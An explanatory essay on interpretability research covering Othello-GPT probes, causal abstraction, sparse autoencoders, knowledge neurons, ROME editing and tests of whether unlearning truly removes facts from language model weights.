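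Yetman claims that the four conditions together are sufficient, not that each is necessary. Someone who can use a map of Toronto only to soak up spilled milk can't exploit the information it carries about the streets. The role condition limits how many contents a representation has. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but its owner does nothing that depends on the ink supply, so the map doesn't represent that.

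"Robust" means that the behaviour survives small changes in circumstances, and how much change it must survive depends on what needs explaining. BERT did well on common tests of whether one sentence follows from another, partly by checking whether the second sentence used only words from the first. It failed on sentences chosen to defeat this shortcut. A state that registers shared words may help explain how BERT passed the common tests, but the failures matter a great deal if the question is whether BERT understands language.

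The philosopher Jacqueline Harding had proposed similar criteria in *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing* (2023). The activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property for some input. Harding judges whether activations represent a property relative to a particular task, whereas Yetman wants a representation to explain behaviour across many tasks, as a map of a city helps with any journey there.

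Yetman leaves out the possibility of misrepresentation, arguing that accuracy alone doesn't explain success. A driver who uses an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and a map that shows only the highways correctly is good enough for someone who never leaves them. But calling a map accurate or partly wrong already assumes that it can be wrong. Without that possibility, a representation would be hard to distinguish from the information in a tree ring, so Harding's criterion seems worth keeping, even if success and failure alone don't show whether a system meets it.

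### A board inside a network

Othello is a two-player game played on a board of 64 squares. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so a single move can change much of the board. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on millions of games written as lists of moves, such as A4, E6, B3. They gave it neither the rules nor any description of a board. At its best, it continued the lists with legal moves 99.99% of the time. They then retrained it without a quarter of the game's possible lines of play, and it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time when tested on games that included them.

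A memorised list of games can't explain Othello-GPT's success, but the success doesn't prove that the model keeps track of the board. Yetman compares the model to a driver who collects her children from school by a route she has never taken before. She may have used a map, but she may also have tried every street or followed a rule such as always turning right.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates better evidence with a hypothetical bird that hears two people calling out their moves in a game and starts calling legal moves itself. Near its perch, the players find two kinds of seeds arranged in a grid that matches the current position. The seeds suggest that the bird is keeping track of the game, and the players could test this by moving one seed and listening to the bird's next call.

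Li and colleagues looked for the equivalent of the seeds with probes that classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes failed and more powerful ones succeeded, which left open how much of the computation the probes had done themselves. Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, and a linear probe succeeded. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one set of labels into the other, but the translation combines ownership with the turn by an operation like XOR, which a linear probe can't carry out. The original labels probably described the content slightly wrongly, and the network registers who owns a disc rather than its colour.

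Nanda and colleagues then added a vector to the network's running vector at every layer to change one square from "yours" to "mine", and the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. This is good evidence that the role condition is met. The linear probe had already shown that the information was present and easy to extract, and the network had shown robust behaviour by predicting legal moves in unfamiliar positions. The intervention also produced a misrepresentation, because the altered activations represented a different board from the one in the actual game, and the network predicted moves that would have been legal on the represented board.

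The board state explains less of the network's behaviour late in a game. Nanda and colleagues noticed that the network often computes its next move before the board at that point, probably because almost every empty square is a legal move by then. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the network also registers which discs a move flips, and that a linear representation of the board appears even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar board features. These features are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one network, although their similarity doesn't show that every model uses them.

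### Swapping states between inputs

Flipping one square tests one variable, while causal abstraction tests a whole algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the method with a network small enough to work through by hand. The network receives two pairs of binary digits. It must output yes if the digits match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. An obvious algorithm uses two intermediate variables. $B_1$ is 1 if the first two digits are equal, $B_2$ is 1 if the last two are equal, and the answer $C$ is 1 if $B_1 = B_2$.

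The network's first layer has four units:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3)$$

Since $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal only when the first two digits are, Geiger and colleagues align this pair of units with $B_1$. They align $h_3$ and $h_4$ with $B_2$. If the alignment is right, swapping activations between inputs should have the effect that the algorithm predicts:

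1. Run the network on 1, 1, 1, 0. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is no.
2. Run it on 1, 0, 0, 0, where the first pair doesn't match, and save the values of $h_1$ and $h_2$.
3. Run it on 1, 1, 1, 0 again, but put the saved values in place of $h_1$ and $h_2$.

The algorithm now has $B_1 = 0$ and $B_2 = 0$, so the answer should change to yes, and in the network it does. Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention. The general requirement is

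$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm and $i$ is an intervention on the network. The map $\omega$ takes $i$ to the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. If the translated states of the altered network always match the values in the altered algorithm, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. This partly meets Chalmers's demand that a real computation would also have gone through the right states in other circumstances.

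In larger networks, a variable rarely corresponds to a distinct group of neurons. Researchers therefore transform the activations with a reversible function $\varphi$, called an alignment map, swap some of the resulting coordinates and transform them back. In distributed alignment search, they train $\varphi$ until the swaps change the outputs as the algorithm predicts. They then test $\varphi$ on new inputs and count how often the algorithm's predictions are right.

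The freedom to transform states can make one computation look like another. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that computes the answer from all four digits in one step. It also compares the first two digits but doesn't use the result. No variable in this circuit corresponds to $B_2$, but if we define $B_2$ as 1 whenever the unused comparison agrees with the answer, the circuit translates exactly into the two-step algorithm. Changing $B_1$ while keeping $B_2$ the same then requires changing the stored answer as well, so the unused comparison seems to affect the answer, but only because the translation links them.

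An abstraction can therefore hold without showing which part of the network represents which variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes this point about exact transformations in general, noting that it applies even if the network and the algorithm agree under every intervention. There can also be several alignments between the same two causal models, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes.

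### Maps that fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the problem is general if alignment maps can be as complicated as one likes. Given a network and any algorithm for the same task, some map makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network, at least for swaps that use values from possible inputs. Two algorithms that reach the answer in quite different ways would then both be correct accounts of how the network does it. The theorem makes five assumptions:

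- The possible inputs form a list that may be infinite, as all finite texts do.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some possible activations that lead to each output.
- The network's neurons can be divided up to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem holds for much the same reason that a lookup table can reproduce any labelling. Because the activations identify the input, a powerful enough map can compute the value of any of the algorithm's variables from them. After a swap, it can supply activations that produce the answer the algorithm predicts, so the map does the computing and the network only turns the result into an output.

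The experiments went further by including networks that can't do the task. In one task, a language model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which represents whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. They tried to align it with open language models from the Pythia family that had between 31 and 410 million parameters. Only those with at least 160 million learned the task. With a non-linear map, they could still align the algorithm with all of the models, and the alignment was perfect for models with random weights.

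In another task, a small network had to compare vectors. With linear maps, information about which vectors were equal seemed to become harder to manipulate by the third layer. This difference between layers disappeared with a non-linear map, so this apparent fact about the network depended on the choice of map.

One remedy is to allow only linear maps. When Sutter and colleagues followed the largest Pythia model through training, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, while the most powerful non-linear map was almost perfectly accurate from the start. But the restriction is justified only if networks encode the relevant variables linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a linear map may miss variables the network has, while a non-linear one may find variables it doesn't have.

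Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of them link causally unrelated features so that the combination behaves like the variable a researcher is looking for. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Maps that only rotate the activations failed on tasks that needed more flexibility, but more flexible linear maps made such false pathways more likely.

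Another remedy is to test maps on unfamiliar inputs. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues also think that questions about which computation a system carries out are best studied alongside generalisation and prediction. The test is useful but incomplete, because the maps did carry over to new sentences when the names were familiar. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and point out that earlier debates about probes never settled how to weigh a readout's accuracy against its complexity.

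The Othello result is less vulnerable to this objection. Nanda and colleagues used directions from a linear probe they had trained to recognise board positions, not to change the network's moves, so their method wasn't designed to make the new moves match the altered board.

### Features and dictionaries

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent features as directions in the space of their activations. A network can then represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, so its activations are points in a plane, and three features have directions 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. If only one feature is present, the dot products of the activations with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing negative numbers with zero leaves 1, 0 and 0. If all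 three are present equally, they cancel out and both neurons' activations are zero. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. Larger layers can represent many more features with little interference, since two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have a dot product with a magnitude of only about 0.03.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It learns to reproduce another network's activations $h$, usually through a middle layer $f$ that is much wider than $h$. A penalty in the loss keeps most units in the middle layer at zero:

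$$f = \max(0, W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d, \qquad L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Each unit in the middle layer has a direction, given by a column of $W_d$, and researchers call the set of these directions a dictionary. They infer what a unit might stand for from the inputs that activate it.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic applied this method to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its original value, the model brought up the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, and described itself as the bridge. Raising a feature for brain science changed the model's choice of the most interesting science from physics to neuroscience. Yetman thinks these features appear to meet all four of his conditions. The experiments show that the features can influence what the model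 writes. But ordinary text may never produce such extreme values, so the experiments are weaker evidence about normal processing than swaps between actual inputs.

The units also depend on the dictionary's size and the penalty $\lambda$, both of which the researcher chooses. Different choices produce coarser or finer features. A small dictionary might have one unit for dogs where a larger one has separate units for several breeds. Williams and colleagues observe that researchers have no principled way to choose between such decompositions, and they question whether there is a single true one. Biologists can describe a neuron as firing or describe the ion channels that make it fire, and neither description is the only correct one. Williams and colleagues consider a decomposition good if it helps people explain, predict and change what a model does.

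That is a sensible standard for a tool. But ion channels are parts of neurons, whereas the units in one dictionary need not be parts of the units in another. Someone who accepts several equally good dictionaries shouldn't present the units in any one of them as the list of features the model really has.

Two experiments from 2025 give more reason for caution about sparse autoencoder features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, dictionaries with about 131,000 units shared only about 30% of their features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Thomas Heap and colleagues found that an automatic procedure rated units from transformers with random weights about as interpretable as units from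 trained ones, so a convincing label for a unit is not evidence that the network learned the feature in training.

### The same information, used in opposite ways

Even when a network has learned to register something, different decisions may use it differently. Suppose two units both rise by 1 when the background of a photograph changes. One output multiplies the first unit by 2 and the second by −2, and adds the results. A probe could detect the change from either unit, but the output stays the same. Another output that multiplies both units by 2 would rise by 4. In general, if $\delta_k$ is the change in unit $k$ and $\ell_k$ is the sensitivity of an output to that unit, the effect of a small change is approximately

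$$\tau = \sum_k \ell_k\, \delta_k$$

*How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (Shu, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, looks for this pattern in real networks. One experiment gave two small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, prompts that assigned attributes to two named people. Shu divided the activations into four blocks before testing, and used prompts with one kind of question to estimate a direction that distinguished people with the same attribute from people with different ones. In both models, each block alone was enough to rank these cases correctly on 256 new pairs of names and the other kind of question. Finding the information in one block would therefore not have been evidence that the other blocks lacked it.

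Shu then made identical changes to the activations under two ways of presenting the prompt, keeping the weights and the possible answers, red and blue, the same. In Qwen2.5, the average effect on the model's scores was +0.0065 with one presentation and −0.0018 with the other, so the same change pushed the answer in opposite directions. These effects are tiny, and the test used only 52 pairs of names. In Llama-3.2, the result depended on which answer words were available.

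The equation holds by definition for small changes, as Shu acknowledges, so it can't be evidence for the theory. A better test was to select groups of units using some images and predict their effects on other images. In a vision transformer, a 10% reduction in one group's response to a changed background made the background matter more to one choice between classes and less to another. The same reduction in a second group had the opposite effects.

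If these results hold more widely, a claim that a model uses a feature needs to specify the decision it uses the feature for. This supports Harding's practice of tying a representation to a task, at least for claims about particular groups of units. Yetman's general verdicts need evidence from several tasks.

### Choosing the wording

These differences in evidence call for different wordings. In the table, z is the property in question.

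| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| A linear probe predicts z on new inputs | "A linear readout can recover z from these activations" |
| The probe does clearly better than on an untrained copy of the network | "Training made z easier to read here" |
| Changing the state changes the output as a change in z would | "In this task, the output depends on this state" |
| The same holds across varied tasks and inputs, and errors in the state lead to matching errors in behaviour | "The network represents z" |
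| Swaps match an algorithm's predictions on unfamiliar inputs, using a simple map that fails on untrained networks | "Under this mapping, the network's computation matches the algorithm" |
| A unit in a sparse autoencoder responds to inputs with z | "This dictionary has a unit that responds to z" |

An intervention supports a claim about z only if it leaves related properties unchanged. Harding suggests checking this with probes for those properties, whose outputs should be nearly the same before and after the intervention. If they aren't, the effect may be due to something else that shares the same activations. If an intervention has no effect, the network may still use z but have a second route to the same output.

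The claim that the weights represent z needs further evidence, because all of these tests concern activations. A successful test of Othello-GPT is evidence that its weights enable it to represent a board during a game, but it doesn't show that any weight or group of weights stands for a square.

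## Whether a fact has a place in the weights

Activations change with every input, but a network can complete "The capital of France is" at any time, so researchers have also searched the weights for single facts. A network with only two weights shows why the search is difficult. It multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

$$y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Suppose a network multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. It has to return 3 for the input (1, 1) and 1 for the input (1, −1), and these two answers stand in for facts. The weights (2, 1) produce them, since 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1. Changing the second answer to 5 while keeping the first at 3 requires the weights (4, −1). Both weights change, although only one fact has changed. The first weight is always the average of the two answers and the second is half their difference, so each weight depends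 on both facts.

Someone could also write the same weights as a sum of multiples of the two inputs:

$$(2, 1) = 1.5\,(1, 1) + 0.5\,(1, -1), \qquad (4, -1) = 1.5\,(1, 1) + 2.5\,(1, -1)$$

Now each fact has its own number. The first number is half the first answer and stays at 1.5, while the second is half the second answer and goes from 0.5 to 2.5. Single weights mix the two facts and directions in the space of weights separate them, but the network is the same under both descriptions. Whether a fact has a place in the network therefore depends on the units someone chooses.

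The second description has a basis, because the answer to (1, −1) depends only on the component of the weights along that direction. But it can't give every fact a separate place when there are more facts than weights. The original network also returns 2 for (1, 0), the average of its other two answers, so nobody can change that 2 without changing at least one of the others.

Large networks also store many things in the same numbers. Each training step on a layer that only multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ adds something to the whole matrix. If $x_t$ is the layer's input at step $t$ and $e_t$ is the correction made at that step, the trained layer's output for a new input $x$ is

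$$Wx = W_0 x + \sum_t e_t\,(x_t \cdot x)$$

where $W_0$ is the random starting matrix. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) points out that any such layer trained by gradient descent can take this form. Every training example may have altered every weight, and the examples that count most for a new input are those whose own inputs had a large dot product with it. The file of weights contains only the total. It doesn't record the separate contributions, just as the number 12 doesn't reveal whether someone added 5 and 7 or 4 and 8.

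### Three meanings of localisation

A survey posted as a preprint in August 2026 argues that researchers disagree about whether knowledge is localised partly because they mean different things by it. It separates three claims:

- *Representational localisation:* a stated readout can recover the fact from a small set of units.
- *Causal localisation:* intervening on a small set of units changes how the network behaves with respect to the fact.
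- *Editable localisation:* someone can change the fact by updating only a restricted part of the weights, without spoiling other facts.

The units may be single weights, neurons, whole layers or directions. With single weights as the units, the two-weight memory fails all three tests. The first weight alone gives only the average of the two answers, setting the second weight to zero turns both answers into 2, and changing either weight alone shifts both answers. With the two directions as the units, the memory passes all three tests. In real networks the tests can give conflicting results, and according to the survey, nobody has yet measured all three rigorously on the same facts.

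### Keys, values and knowledge neurons

The modern search for facts began with the feed-forward part of the transformer. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, rewrote its calculation as a sum over its units:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $k_i$ holds the weights leading into unit $i$, $v_i$ holds the weights leading out of it, and $f$ is the layer's simple fixed function. If $x$ has a large dot product with the "key" $k_i$, the layer adds a large multiple of the "value" $v_i$ to its output. These keys and values are weights, unlike the keys and values in attention, which are activations.

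Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 key-value pairs in each layer. They picked 160 keys at random, found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key and an average of 3.6 per key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television shows. To interpret a value, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the matrix the network uses to score possible next tokens. In the upper layers, the top-scoring token matched the next token in the key's strongest example for up to 3.5% of the pairs, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. In the first ten layers, the two almost never matched.

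These results make the layer look like a memory, but hardly one that stores each fact in its own place. "Ends in *substitutes*" is a pattern, not a fact, and even in the upper layers more than 96% of the values didn't match in this way. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single value, so the prediction came from a combination of values. Researchers still use the comparison, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the layer, under one interpretation, as a module for retrieving knowledge.

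A few months later, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for individual facts. They gave BERT sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and measured how much each feed-forward neuron contributed to the probability of "Dublin". They raised each neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up the rate at which the probability changed at each step. A neuron that scores highly on one sentence may be reacting to that sentence's grammar, so they kept only neurons that scored highly on most wordings of the fact.

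This left 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact on average. Switching them off reduced the probability of the right answer by 29%, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Neurons chosen only for being active had almost no effect. Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts by subtracting the vector for the old answer from these neurons' value weights and adding eight times the vector for the new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they altered random neurons.

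The number of neurons is small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted a threshold until the average was between two and five. When those neurons were switched off, the right answer kept about 71% of its probability on average, so other parts of the network must also have supported it. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared almost none. Some of the neurons may therefore be tied to the relation "capital of" more than to Dublin. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that the same method picks out neurons for grammatical patterns just as well, and that altering them often changes the probabilities without changing the answer.

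### Tracing and rewriting a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, made the most influential case that facts have a place. They first located the activations that matter when a model recalls a fact, using a method called causal tracing:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and save all the activations.
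2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that it usually loses the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation vector, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject ("needle" here), recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered at most 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers carries the result to the end of the sentence.

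This was evidence about activations. To test the weights, they devised a method of editing called ROME, which treats the second feed-forward matrix $W$ as a larger version of the two-weight memory. The key $k_*$ is the vector that reaches this matrix when the model has read the subject. The value $v_*$ is an output that makes the model give the new answer, which they find by optimisation. The edit is

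$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the other keys in use, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. For example, suppose the weights (2, 1) return 3 for the key (1, 1) and 2 for the key $k_*$ = (1, 0), and we want to change the second answer to 5. Adding 3 times $k_*$ to the weights gives (5, 1), which returns 5 for the second key but, because the keys overlap, also changes the first answer to 6. With $C$ computed from both keys, $C^{-1}k_*$ is (1, −1), which is orthogonal to the first key. Adding 3 times this vector to the original weights gives (5, −2), which returns 5 for the second key and still returns 3 for the first.

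In GPT-2 XL, the matrix that ROME edits has 1,600 by 6,400 entries, or about 10 million weights, and an edit generally changes nearly all of them slightly. The "place" ROME writes to is therefore a direction in that matrix, not a handful of weights.

Meng and colleagues tested it on false statements, such as the claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The table gives some of their results for GPT-2 XL, in percent. The last column shows results for related subjects whose answers should stay the same.

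| Method | Prefers the new answer | Still does when reworded | Keeps the right answer for related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

After ROME's edit, the model described Curie as a collaborator of the surgeon Joseph Lister but still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy. Ordinary training also taught the model the new answer, but it caused many errors about other people. Editing the knowledge neurons barely worked in this model.

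But an edit changes less than we would expect when a person changes their mind. Meng and colleagues found that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* also found that ROME's edits carry over poorly to reversed statements and synonyms. ROME changes an association from a subject to an answer, which is narrower than a fact.

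### Editing where the fact is not

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, that should also be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers. They traced 652 facts that the model could state correctly and used ROME to edit each one at nine layers. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the usual editing range, yet edits within that range still succeeded.

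Across facts, the tracing result at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, had a correlation of −0.13 with the success of an edit there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in success each factor could explain:

| Information used to predict success | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing result | 1.6% |
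| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The results were similar with other editing methods, models and datasets. Hase and colleagues also changed the editing task to resemble tracing, by adding noise to the subject and training the edit to restore the right answer. Tracing results then predicted editing success to some extent, but the choice of layer still mattered much more.

The 94.7% is less impressive given that most of the variation probably comes from the last layer, where edits failed. Edits scored above 96% on average at every other tested layer. It is more surprising that editing works at nearly every layer. The structure of a transformer helps explain this, because each layer adds its output to the same running vector, so a late layer can outweigh the contributions of earlier ones without removing them. A successful edit shows that a layer can supply an answer, but doesn't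 show that the same layer supplied the old one.

Defenders of tracing have several replies. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. If so, edits should succeed across a range of layers. Tracing also measures which activations matter in recalling a fact, while an edit changes weights, so the August 2026 survey treats the results as evidence for two different claims, causal and editable localisation. Hase and colleagues themselves still consider tracing a reasonable way to study how models express facts. With these replies, defenders can keep tracing as a method, but they have to give up inferring that a fact was stored where it was edited.

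Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, challenged that inference using truthfulness, which is a general tendency rather than a single fact. Earlier researchers had used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) in a 7-billion-weight model, and had made its answers more truthful by adding a vector to those heads' outputs. The same method worked far less well on 16 random heads, which looked like strong evidence that truthfulness was located in the chosen ones. Wang and Veitch then searched for the best possible edit at each location. With these edits, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the results of retraining the output weights of all the heads. They also tested 24 randomly picked heads one at a time, and five were as effective on their own, though the probes had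 rated none of the five highly.

The original comparison misled people because the probes and the edits relied on the same statistics, so the editing method worked best where the probes worked best. A fair test of whether a fact is stored in one location must also use the best edit for each alternative location.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes a related difficulty with switching parts off. Researchers have found models in which several groups of components do the same job, and others in which some components take over when another is disabled. A part can therefore matter in normal use even if the model still gives the same answer without it.

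Practice has changed less than one might expect from the evidence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, survey more than 200 papers and still recommend finding the responsible components before changing them. They justify editing single neurons or matrices by citing findings that these weights "densely encode specific factual knowledge". Their recommendation can be sound engineering advice, since ROME does work at layer 6, but its success there is weak evidence that the fact was at layer 6 before the edit.

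### Neurons that depend on the wording

Dai and colleagues had assumed that different wordings of a fact use the same neurons. In 2025, Chen, Cao and colleagues tested this in *Knowledge Localization*, using GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They identified the knowledge neurons for each wording of a fact, then calculated the share of all these neurons that appeared for more than one wording. If the first wording gave neurons A and B, the second B and C, and the third D, only B would repeat, so the score would be 1 out of 4, or 0.25.

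In Llama 3, three methods of finding the neurons all classed the same 77% of facts as inconsistent, compared with 42% in GPT-2. Even the facts that counted as consistent in Llama 3 had average scores below 0.2. The phrases "has the position of" and "holds the position of" gave similar patterns of neurons for Suleiman I's position as shah, but different ones for Christoph Ahlhaus's position as mayor.

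Chen and colleagues then erased neurons by setting their weights to zero. In Llama 3, erasing the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact hardly affected other wordings. The carryover scored 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.30 for consistent facts. Erasing the neurons for every wording together raised the score to 0.40, but it also roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. They concluded that the neurons are tied to the question more than to the fact, and that attention helps select which neurons supply the answer.

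The neurons mattered for the wording used to find them, since erasing them worked about as well on that wording for inconsistent facts as for consistent ones. Still, ROME's edits carried over to more than 96% of rewordings. Those rewordings kept the subject's name, and ROME uses the subject's vector as its key. A fact without a stable set of neurons might therefore still have a fairly stable direction, as in the two-weight memory. But ROME may only be overriding the several routes by which the model reaches its answer.

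### What unlearning leaves behind

Developers sometimes want a model to lose facts altogether, such as instructions for making a weapon. "Unlearning" methods train it until it no longer gives the answers. This could mean that the facts have gone from the weights, or only that the model has stopped expressing them. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a test that can tell the difference without knowing where the facts were:

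1. Apply an unlearning method to a set of facts until the model answers badly.
2. Divide the facts into two groups, chosen so that knowing one group is no help in guessing the other.
3. Train the model again on the first group.
4. Test it on the second group.

The dates of historical events suit this test because learning one event's date doesn't reveal the date of an unrelated event. If retraining a model on one group of dates also restores its answers about a second group, the retraining can't have taught it those answers, so the information must still have been in the weights.

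The two-weight memory shows this effect if we add a third weight, $g$, that multiplies the whole output, so that $y = g\,(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$. At the start, $g = 1$ and the other weights are (2, 1). Suppose unlearning sets $g$ to 0, which makes both answers 0 but leaves the other two weights unchanged. We then retrain in small steps on only the first fact, that (1, 1) returns 3. At first only $g$ moves, because changing the other weights has no effect on the output while $g$ is 0. Later they move too, but only along (1, 1), which doesn't change the second fact's part of the weights. When the first answer is back at 3, $g$ is about 0.92. The second answer, originally 1, is also about 0.92, even though the retraining didn't include the second fact.

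Deeb and Roger found the same thing in language models. For facts learned in the original training, retraining on the first group recovered 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. Facts the researchers had added through a short extra round of training were harder to recover, so testing only such facts can make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

The test resembles a measure of usable information in which the reader may retrain the model but can't know the facts in question. If the facts return, that is strong evidence that they were still there, but if they don't, that is weaker evidence of absence, because a longer or cleverer attack might recover them. Neither result shows which weights held them.

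Later work found more lasting ways to remove facts, and the most effective ones replace the weights or keep the facts out of training altogether. Bruce Lee, Addie Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a fresh network to imitate the outputs of a model after unlearning. The new network learned the behaviour the model still showed, but not the hidden abilities that retraining could have revived. A variant that needs less computation partly scrambles the old weights and then trains them to imitate the same outputs. It resisted relearning about as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80% of the computation. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out text about biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of later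 training on 300 million tokens of such text.

Knowing where a fact is stored may still help with removing it. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Phillip Guo, Aaquib Syed and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which components to retrain. Unlearning was harder to reverse when they retrained the parts that look up facts about a subject than when they retrained the parts with the largest effect on the output. This partly answers Hase and colleagues, because removal may depend on location even if overwriting doesn't. But in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025), Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues set up cases in which they knew which weights held the target facts, and restricting unlearning to those weights did not reliably improve the result.

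### Networks with addresses

Researchers can also decide in advance where a topic will go. Alex Cloud, who later worked on *Subliminal Learning*, and other colleagues introduced a way to do this in *Gradient Routing* (2024). The network runs as usual, but a mask controls which weights each training example may change:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\, m_i(x)\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

The number $m_i(x)$ is 1 if the example $x$ may update weight $i$ and 0 otherwise. If texts about viruses can update only one block of weights, most of what the network learns about viruses should end up there, and deleting the block should remove it. In a small demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits so that one half of its middle layer handled 0 to 4 and the other half 5 to 9.

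The method tolerates some labelling mistakes. Once the chosen block handles a topic well, an unlabelled text on that topic produces smaller errors, and so smaller changes to the weights outside the block. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Igor Shilov, Cloud and colleagues used a refined version to confine knowledge of biology to chosen weights in a model trained on Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, deleting those weights gave a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than filtering the data did. Retraining the model to recover the biology took seven times as many steps as it did after a standard unlearning method.

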